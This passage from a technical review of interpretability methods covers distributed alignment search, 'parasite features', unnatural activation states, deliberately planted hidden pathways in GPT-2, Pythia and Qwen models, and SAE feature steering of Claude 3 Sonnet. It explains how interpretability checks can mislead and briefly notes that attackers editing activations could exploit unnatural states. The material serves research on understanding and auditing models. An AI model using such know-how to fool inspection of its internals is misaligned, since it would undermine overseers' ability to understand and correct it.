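Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard the cases as facts about how networks represent information. Activations vary in the directions that earlier layers produce, and these usually overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine feature can have an inert part.

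Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the h₃ direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as genuine. It splits into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would qualify as an illusion under the test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 first, as the formula for a swap requires, gives an output of 5. The remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish a genuine direction from a spurious one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP block writes to hundreds of coordinates and the remainders of two directions can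 differ.

The labels "inert" and "dormant" also depend on the choice of axes. Wu and colleagues compare the small network to the calculation x − x + x. Its hidden state contributes x to the output along (1, 1, 0)/√2, −x along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and x through h₃. We can say that h₃ carries the signal and the other two contributions cancel, or that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries it and the other two cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this point for their toy example. They consider it implausible in GPT-2, where it would mean that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains two signals that cancel exactly.

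Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They would treat such a score as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large reduction in preference may mean little. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50 per cent but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

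In the experiment on facts, each direction came from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this in effect tests an algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and that many directions could pass that test. They want researchers to train on many examples and test on different ones.

The GPT-2 evidence is therefore weaker than it first appears. It shows that DAS can find a partly working direction in a place the network hardly uses for the task, but not that a direction with a *high* interchange intervention accuracy can be spurious. The two groups also agree on where the position information is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, they got an accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP block.

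### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, one direction in the MLP layer has a large effect and the whole layer has almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits an activation vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the rest of the layer's activation has an opposing effect.

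In the three-neuron network, copying everything raises the output by 4. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes +4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and h₃ contributes +4. If the approximation holds in GPT-2's MLP layer, the rest of that layer must contribute about −55 percentage points.

DAS tends to select such parts because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation vector before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with cross-entropy had three times that effect. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, it came close in all fourteen models they tested.

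In earlier layers, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole-vector swap at most of the places Tanyel and Ayvaz examined, including some where the swap had no significant effect. They recommend reporting the swap's effect next to that of every learned intervention, because the swap involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. If the learned intervention has a larger effect, the objective has inflated it. But a direction that isn't genuine can also match the swap, as in the three-neuron network, where copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as copying everything.

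### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Rotations can only find variables that the network stores along straight directions. There is growing evidence that networks store some properties non-linearly, which is a reason to allow more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with no limit on flexibility, DAS can align any network with any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
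- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activation vector.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activation vector identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the value of any variable from it. Since every output can be produced by some activation vector, the map can also turn each swapped vector into one that produces the required answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

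They also tested the idea on networks that don't meet the last assumption. With random weights, a small network reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a version of the earlier shape-matching task, and language models reached 100 per cent on indirect object identification. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, which only began to learn this task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only as the model learned the task.

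Flexible maps also made differences between layers harder to see. With a rotation, the alignment for the matching task became much worse in the third layer, but with a non-linear map it was nearly perfect in all three. For one algorithm, which needed a variable holding the first item's identity, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every map Sutter and colleagues trained. They attribute this to the maps' lack of capacity, since the network did seem to contain the information.

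"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" is named for the resulting problem. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but with no limit on the maps, the researcher can confirm any hypothesis about the network. The paper gives no principled rule for choosing a level of complexity in between. Testing the maps on different material is a partial remedy. In indirect object identification, the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences.

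### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps are not safe, despite what the dilemma might suggest. The paper starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so the model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A direction in one of the model's layers influences whether the verb is singular or plural.

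They then add one neuron with no outgoing connections to that layer. Its activation is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The enlarged model gives the same outputs as the original on every input, so the subject's gender does not affect whether the model's verbs are singular or plural.

An alignment map can still make it look as if gender affects whether the verb is singular or plural. Let g be the new neuron's activation and n the value along the number direction, negative for singular and positive for plural. Suppose "man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "woman" gives (1, −1), and the map is linear with coordinates g and n − 2g. For "man", the second coordinate is −1 + 2 = 1. Copying g from "woman" sets the first coordinate to 1 and keeps the second at 1, so n must rise to 3. Because n is now positive, the model continues the sentence about the man with "are".

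As with the features F and G earlier, the effect depends on what the map holds constant. A researcher who changes g while holding n constant will see no change. The swap is a well-defined intervention once the map is fixed, but it is a mistake to describe its result as an effect of gender.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term *parasite feature* for the variable that such a map appears to reveal. It combines a discriminating direction, which separates the inputs by some property, with a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the two directions are causally independent in the network. The researchers don't formally define causal independence, but they consider either of two conditions generally sufficient. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as the subject's gender and the verb's number. The second is that the directions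 don't interact in the network, so moving along the discriminating direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

They regard the cases found by Makelov and colleagues as a special kind of parasite feature. In general, the steering direction need not be dormant, and the discriminating direction need not be inert, because the network may use it for other tasks. The edited activations may therefore resemble those the network produces on other inputs, which makes a parasite feature harder to detect by looking for unnatural states.

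### The conditions for joining two directions

The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map will join a discriminating direction d to a steering direction s, both of length 1:

- *Steering.* The network shows one behaviour whenever s · h is above a threshold δ_steer, and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below −δ_steer.
- *Discrimination.* The reading d · h is above δ_disc for every input that has the property and below −δ_disc for every input that lacks it.
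- *Sufficient separation.* The two directions are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

Here *gap* is the shortest distance between any ordinary steering reading and a steering threshold, and *max* is the largest size of an ordinary steering reading. *Spread* is the largest difference in d · h between two inputs that both have the property or both lack it.

The proof constructs a map for which the swap is

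h′ = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) w,

where w is a mixture of d and s. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but a general linear map can read along d and write along w. Let k = w · s, the amount by which the steering reading changes for each unit of difference along d. The proof then needs a suitable value of k.

If the source has the property and the base lacks it, their readings along d differ by more than 2δ_disc. The steering reading must move at most max + δ_steer to cross the far threshold, so any k above (max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc) is large enough. If both inputs are in the same class, their readings differ by at most the spread, so any k below gap/spread leaves the output unchanged. The separation condition guarantees that some k lies between these limits.

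For example, suppose the gender readings are between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, the number readings are between −1.1 and −0.9, and δ_steer is 0.5. Then δ_disc is about 0.9, the spread is 0.2, the gap is 0.4, and max is 1.1. The factor k must be above 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89, and below 0.4/0.2 = 2. With k = 1.5, swapping between a man and a woman moves the number reading by at least 2.7, which makes the verb plural. Swapping between two men moves it by at most 0.3, so the verb stays singular.

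The case where both sentences have female subjects does not quite fit. The proof shows only that the swap leaves the output unchanged, so the verb is still "is", whereas an algorithm that gives every woman a plural verb would require "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat "no change" as the correct result in their experiment when both subjects have the same gender.

They prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify the difference between the inputs, so δ_disc itself must be larger than max + δ_steer. The example fails this requirement because 0.9 is less than 1.6, but would meet it if the gender readings were three times as large.

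### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations, applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and then swapped one of those two.

Their first task tests whether the subject's gender can control the verb's number in pythia-1b, this time without an added neuron. They trained the map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others, editing the residual stream at the subject's last token. The map had strong effects in many layers, while rotations had weaker, less consistent effects. A competent model should not link gender to verb number, so the success almost certainly comes from the map.

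The same task gave mixed results in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap with the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so restricting the search to rotations would not have prevented the swap from working in that model.

In their second task, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a feature that researchers had seriously proposed: a variable in which Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry when it adds. To add 27 and 64, for example, one can carry one to the tens because 7 + 4 is above 9. If the model stores this carry as a variable, copying "no carry" from its run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In an earlier benchmark, rotations could not align the model with this variable. The map that Sutter, Yao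 and colleagues trained on 34,400 pairs succeeded with high accuracy on 1,000 others.

They then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used at layer 20, where the swap worked best. The model still got 98.8 per cent of additions right, compared with 99.1 per cent unmodified and an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on this subspace to add numbers, although editing it changes the answers. The evidence is not conclusive, because later components can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

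In a further experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to use the carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition changes a sum by 7 when there is a carry, yet every map succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Success at changing the answer by 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable in this way. These results don't rule out such a variable, which the model might store non-linearly.

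In another example, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The map learned to control this judgement using the sentence's topic, which was either entertainment or food. Swapping between topics multiplied the odds of the target label over the other label by about 37, even though none of the test nouns or adjectives had appeared in training.

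### A geometric test

To see how the swaps worked, Sutter, Yao and colleagues mapped the plane formed by the two learned coordinates. For each point in the plane, they took a random test prompt, moved its activations to that point, and recorded how the output changed.

In both the gender task and the carry task, the two classes of prompt formed separate clusters along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other, perpendicular diagonal. Both clusters lay in the region where the output did not change. The direction that separated the classes was thus unrelated to the direction that changed the output, and the swap worked by moving activations to a region where neither class normally lies.

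As a comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, such as "key" with "is" and "keys" with "are". The singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form, and moving from one cluster to the other was enough to change the verb.

The constructed example shows why the test works. "Man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" is at (1, −1), and the verb becomes plural when the second coordinate, n, rises above zero. Copying only the map's first coordinate from "woman" moves "man" to (1, 3) and makes the verb plural. Copying both of the map's coordinates moves "man" to (1, −1), where "woman" is, and the verb stays singular. For genuine agreement, copying both coordinates would also change the verb. A researcher could therefore run a simpler check by copying the whole learned subspace instead of one coordinate. This check applies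 Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison to two dimensions.

The published test relies on inspecting a plot and sets no numerical threshold for when two directions count as unrelated. A right angle between the two directions is only one sign of a parasite feature, since the theorem also covers directions that overlap.

### What a defender of causal abstraction can require

These results undermine the inference from a high score to the claim that the network uses the algorithm, though they don't refute the theory of causal abstraction. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. Defenders of the theory can require more evidence, and the experiments give some idea of how much each requirement would help.

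Restricting the class of maps avoids the most serious form of the non-linear dilemma. It also prevents the carry result, since rotations fail on that task. But rotations found the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small and did as well as the more flexible map on the gender task in GPT2-medium. The restriction can also miss a genuine variable if the network stores it in a form that rotations cannot recover.

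Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training examples, such as the non-linear maps that failed on new names. It is less useful for detecting parasite features, which generalise because the discriminating and steering directions do. The sentiment map, for example, worked on entirely new words. A better test might change the context in ways that should break an accidental link, such as using plural subjects in the gender task.

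Requiring a feature to be necessary as well as sufficient is more effective. If a feature encodes a variable that the network needs, removing it should harm performance on the task, but removing the carry subspace barely harmed it. This requirement can also reject genuine features, because a network may store the same information twice or compensate for the loss. It cannot be applied to the gender task, because the model never performs that task.

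Wu and colleagues could reply that a parasite feature reflects a real fact about the network, which is that this edit has this effect. That is true, and someone who wants to control the model may need nothing more. Sutter, Yao and colleagues answer that if almost any pair of suitable directions passes the test, passing is weak evidence of how the network computes its outputs. The gender example supports their argument, because the added neuron does not affect anything the unedited model does.

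They also suggest that SAEs could have the same problem, if an SAE compressed a discriminating direction and a steering direction into one feature, but they did not test any SAEs. This is possible because an SAE's encoder and decoder directions can differ. However, SAE training favors such features less than DAS does, because it doesn't take the model's output into account. An SAE feature would join unrelated directions only by chance or because the two often vary together in the activations.

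## Interventions that put the network in unnatural states

In the gender and carry experiments, the learned swaps worked by moving activations to a region where activations from neither class of prompt normally lie. Such an edit can be well-defined and still reveal little about how the network handles ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues call the resulting states *divergent representations*. Whether the divergence matters depends on how later layers process it and on what the researcher wants to conclude.

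### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Copying a neuron's value from one real input to another can produce an unnatural state, because values that each occur naturally may not occur together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the states belonging to one class fill a disc of radius r. One input gives the state (r, 0), measured from the disc's centre, and another gives (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

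Grant and colleagues prove that swapping any coordinates between any two states in the class always gives another state in the class only if the class contains every combination of the coordinates' values. If the class is also a convex region (one without dents or holes), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Swaps can therefore produce states outside a disc, or outside a tilted box unless the researcher first rotates the coordinates to align with its sides.

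A far stricter standard requires that some prompt produce exactly the edited state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never meets this standard. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the states they produce form a countable set of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has probability zero of producing another point in the set.

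Mishra and colleagues also tested three small chat models with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unedited activations, but it found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back. They conclude that steering a model into some behaviour does not show that a prompt could produce the same behaviour.

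However, requiring an exact match is too strict as a general test of naturalness. Changing one activation by a billionth would also fail the test, even though it would barely affect the later layers. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

### How far common edits move the activations

Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods shift activations from their natural distribution in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first method, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. The second replaces activations with their SAE reconstructions, and the third swaps a variable found by distributed alignment search (DAS). The researchers compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one sample must move to match the other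 sample. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between natural samples.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared SAE reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.91 and 2.60. These reconstructions contain no feature edits, so a researcher who edits a feature by direct decoding starts from a somewhat unnatural state.

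Copying a whole activation vector from another prompt avoids this problem at the edited site, but the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes interactions with the states of other components. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others altogether.

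### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

Some divergence has no effect on the later computation. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the state (4, 0) was unnatural because the two activations were always equal on ordinary inputs. If the next layer uses only their sum, (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same effect on it, so the difference between them lies in the behavioural null-space.

Divergence can also be harmless if the later layers use only part of the information in a variable. Suppose a variable b is around 5 when another variable, a, is high and around 1 when a is low, but the later layers respond only to whether b is positive. Copying b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a combination that never normally occurs, but the output stays the same because b is still positive.

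Grant and colleagues call divergence *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an edit. Their example is a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

U₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
U₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
U₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two ordinary states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A researcher adds this difference to the two class-B states to turn them into A.

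| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (U₁, U₂, U₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through U₃, which is inactive in all four ordinary states. The second works through U₁, which ordinary class-A inputs also use.

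Grant and colleagues point out that the first edit fails if the edited state is moved to the nearest point between the two ordinary class-A states. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original success. But the same correction also undoes the second edit, which did not use the hidden unit. In both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A states, where all three units are zero. The network does not classify this average as A, so a point between natural states is not necessarily natural.

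A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, U₃ also contributes to a third class, C, whose score is U₃ + v − 1, where v depends on the context. After the first edit, U₃ is 0.5 and the other classes score 0.25, so the network predicts C once v exceeds 0.75. On the ordinary states, v would have to exceed 1.25. An experimenter who tests only contexts with v below 0.75 will see the expected answer every time. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change* and recommend testing edits in varied contexts, although it is impossible to test every context.

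### Why the verdict depends on the claim

In a talk on this work, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming, after a successful edit, to have found *a* pathway that does something and claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. The first edit in the table supports the claim that activating U₃ can make the network choose A, but not that the network normally recognises A this way.

Even divergence in the null-space can undermine a claim. Moving the two-neuron layer from (2, 2) to (4, 0) is harmless for a claim about the sum, which stays at 4. But it doubles the first neuron's contribution and removes the second's, so it is misleading for a claim about how much each neuron contributes. Conversely, to show that the network doesn't respond to some direction, a researcher has to move the activations along it, even if no ordinary input does. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that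 any list of harmless edits could serve every purpose.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Researchers can discourage divergence while training DAS by adding a penalty, such as the counterfactual latent loss introduced in *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025). If a swap should produce a state where one variable has the value u and another has the value w, this loss uses the average of natural activation vectors from inputs with those values. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped vector and this average.

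Grant and colleagues added the penalty to an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. A small weight on the penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They then used a small network trained on artificial data to test a version of the penalty restricted to the directions that represent the variables. The earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Alignments trained this way on one group of classes also transferred better to another group. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on new classes.

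To use the penalty, researchers need to know the variables' values and find natural inputs with the required combination. In the language-model experiment, they had to generate new inputs to do this. The penalty also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling the two apart. They also acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

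### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows which successful edits used the network's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 configurations. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

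Each planted unit reads one direction u in the input x of a later MLP block and computes

ReLU(u · x − b).

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest reading on any of their prompts, so the unit is zero on all of them and the model's answers do not change. An edit that pushes the reading above b activates the unit, which then influences which answer the model chooses.

The planted pathways are of four kinds. The first consists of new neurons, the second overdrives single existing neurons, and the third spreads the extra signal over 64 existing neurons. All three push at least some neurons outside their usual range. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its range on ordinary prompts, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

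To label an edit, Liu and Chen repeated it with the planted pathways switched off. If the edit had first produced the intended answer but the answer flipped in the repeat, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

### Distance compared with clamping

The obvious warning sign is an edited activation vector that lies far from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured how far in several ways, including the distance to the nearest natural vector and to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest.

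They also devised a test for the later layers, called *hidden-pathway contribution*. It records each later neuron's range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the edited run. It then repeats the edited run with every later neuron clamped to its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In Grant and colleagues' example, U₃ is always zero for ordinary class-A inputs, so it is clamped to zero, which reduces the first edit's score from 0.5 to 0. The second edit keeps its score because U₁ is within its usual range.

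Liu and Chen compared the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher score.

On the gender task, the two distances had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway. On the verb task, their AUROCs never exceeded 0.62. Successes that used a planted pathway were thus often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one.

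Clamping had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 on both tasks for the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range. The test is designed to detect these pathways, so Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check. When every neuron stayed in range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The table shows gender-task results for overdriven neurons and for in-range pathways, with distance measured from the fitted surface.

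| Model | Overdriven: distance | Overdriven: clamping | In range: distance | In range: clamping | In range: projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows why in-range pathways are hard to detect. A layer computes

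y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and on ordinary inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, the same output as the second state, although h₂ normally has no net influence. Each of the four values can also occur on ordinary inputs with a negative y, in which case clamping them one by one changes nothing. The anomaly is that h₁ and h₂ differ.

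To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen tried a version that moves each later layer's activations to the nearest point on a surface fitted to similar natural activations, then clamps them. This helped considerably with the Pythia models but left Qwen at chance on the gender task (last column). It reached 0.85 for Qwen on the verb task with in-range pathways.

### Trained edits find the hidden pathways

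Liu and Chen then trained DAS on models containing the planted pathways. In 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task, more than half of the effect came from pathways that push neurons out of range. On the verb task, where the normal signal is strong, that share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but between 17 and 76 per cent in the larger models.

In a further test, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or any of the 32 directions along which the activations vary most. DAS still changed the answer in 8 to 26 per cent of gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. This partly supports Makelov and colleagues' side of the dispute described in the previous section, because it shows that optimisation finds hidden pathways when they exist and are easy to use. But Liu and Chen planted these pathways, so the experiment does not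 estimate how often they arise on their own.

On GPT-2, Liu and Chen also tried penalising DAS for producing unnatural activations in the later layers. In the gender runs with out-of-range pathways, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. This penalty addresses the problem more directly than one at the edited layer, where distance was a poor guide. However, the restricted searches succeeded less often with the penalty, and 92 to 100 per cent of their remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

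### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also looked for hidden pathways in models without planted ones. They counted the successful edits that lost more under clamping than the typical margin of an ordinary decision. They tested copying whole activation vectors, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS mixed with a random direction. At most 0.8 per cent of successful edits met this criterion for any method and task in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen.

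Restricted DAS gave a different result for Qwen. Liu and Chen excluded the ordinary DAS direction and either one or four of the directions of greatest variation. On the verb task, about 30 per cent of successes depended on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 with one high-variation direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 did. All of these cases came from edits at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. The same kind of search in Pythia-6.9B, with one high-variation direction excluded, produced 2,232 successes across three tasks, none of which depended on out-of-range activity.

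Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they can't confirm that the model never uses these mechanisms on ordinary inputs. Later layers may also respond to the clamping itself, which can make an edit look more dependent on unusual activity than it is.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that relied on in-range combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only every second MLP layer, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or through another token's activations.

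### When to stay within natural states

The case for keeping the network in natural states is strongest when the aim is to explain its ordinary behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's activations across questions with the same correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. They then moved the model's activations from one day's average to another's, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the loop.

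The model's most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention. The total was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line, and across four tasks the curve did 2.8 times better on average. They also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the resulting paths followed the loop more closely than a straight line did.

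The straight and curved routes have the same endpoints, so an experiment that only replaces Monday's average with Thursday's would give the same result either way. The curve's advantage also depends on how curved the natural states are. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), straight-line steering on synthetic data broke down only when the curvature was high.

Keeping activations natural may also help researchers who want to control a model. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion activation vectors. After steering along an SAE feature's decoder direction, they added noise to the edited vector and let the diffusion model clean it up. Across 500 features of a Llama model, this gave more fluent text for the same amount of the intended concept. Some failures of SAE steering therefore come from unnatural activations. But the clean-up also moves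 the activations in directions other than the decoder direction, so the result is harder to interpret as the effect of that feature.

Restricting edits to natural states can also limit explanation by hiding the separate effects of neurons that always vary together, much as a natural macro-intervention on total cholesterol averages over the different effects of LDL and HDL. The restriction requires researchers to choose which inputs count as ordinary. Liu and Chen estimated the usual ranges from the same sentence templates they edited, and another collection of text would give different ranges.

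When the goal is only to change a model's behaviour, an unnatural state may be the whole purpose of the edit, since the model does not produce the desired behaviour by itself. Liu and Chen accept that out-of-range computation may be fine if the claim is just that editing a subspace is enough to control the output. Attackers who can modify a model's activations can also use any state that works, so developers who want to know whether such an attack is possible have to test unnatural states as well.

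## Steering features to change what a model does

A developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour doesn't need the edit to explain how the model normally works. The edit still has to produce the intended behaviour, leave other behaviour unchanged and keep the model's text usable. SAE features looked promising for this because each one comes with a label. To make a model less biased, a developer could look for a feature labelled "bias" and reduce its activation.

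### Anthropic's test on social bias

In an early demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues then tested whether such edits work reliably. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steered each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. At each strength, they added the same multiple of the feature's direction at every token, including those in the user's question. They measured general knowledge with two standard tests and social bias with BBQ, a set of questions covering nine kinds of bias. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

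For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Some edits outside it made the model unusable.

Within this range, several features had roughly the effects one would expect from their labels. Raising the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17 per cent and the disability-bias score by 7 per cent, without making the answers less accurate.

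Other effects were unexpected. The pro-life feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9 per cent. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent. That feature's label came from the texts that activate it, so it describes a topic, not which way the feature pushes the model. Anthropic concludes that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effects to match the contexts that activate it.

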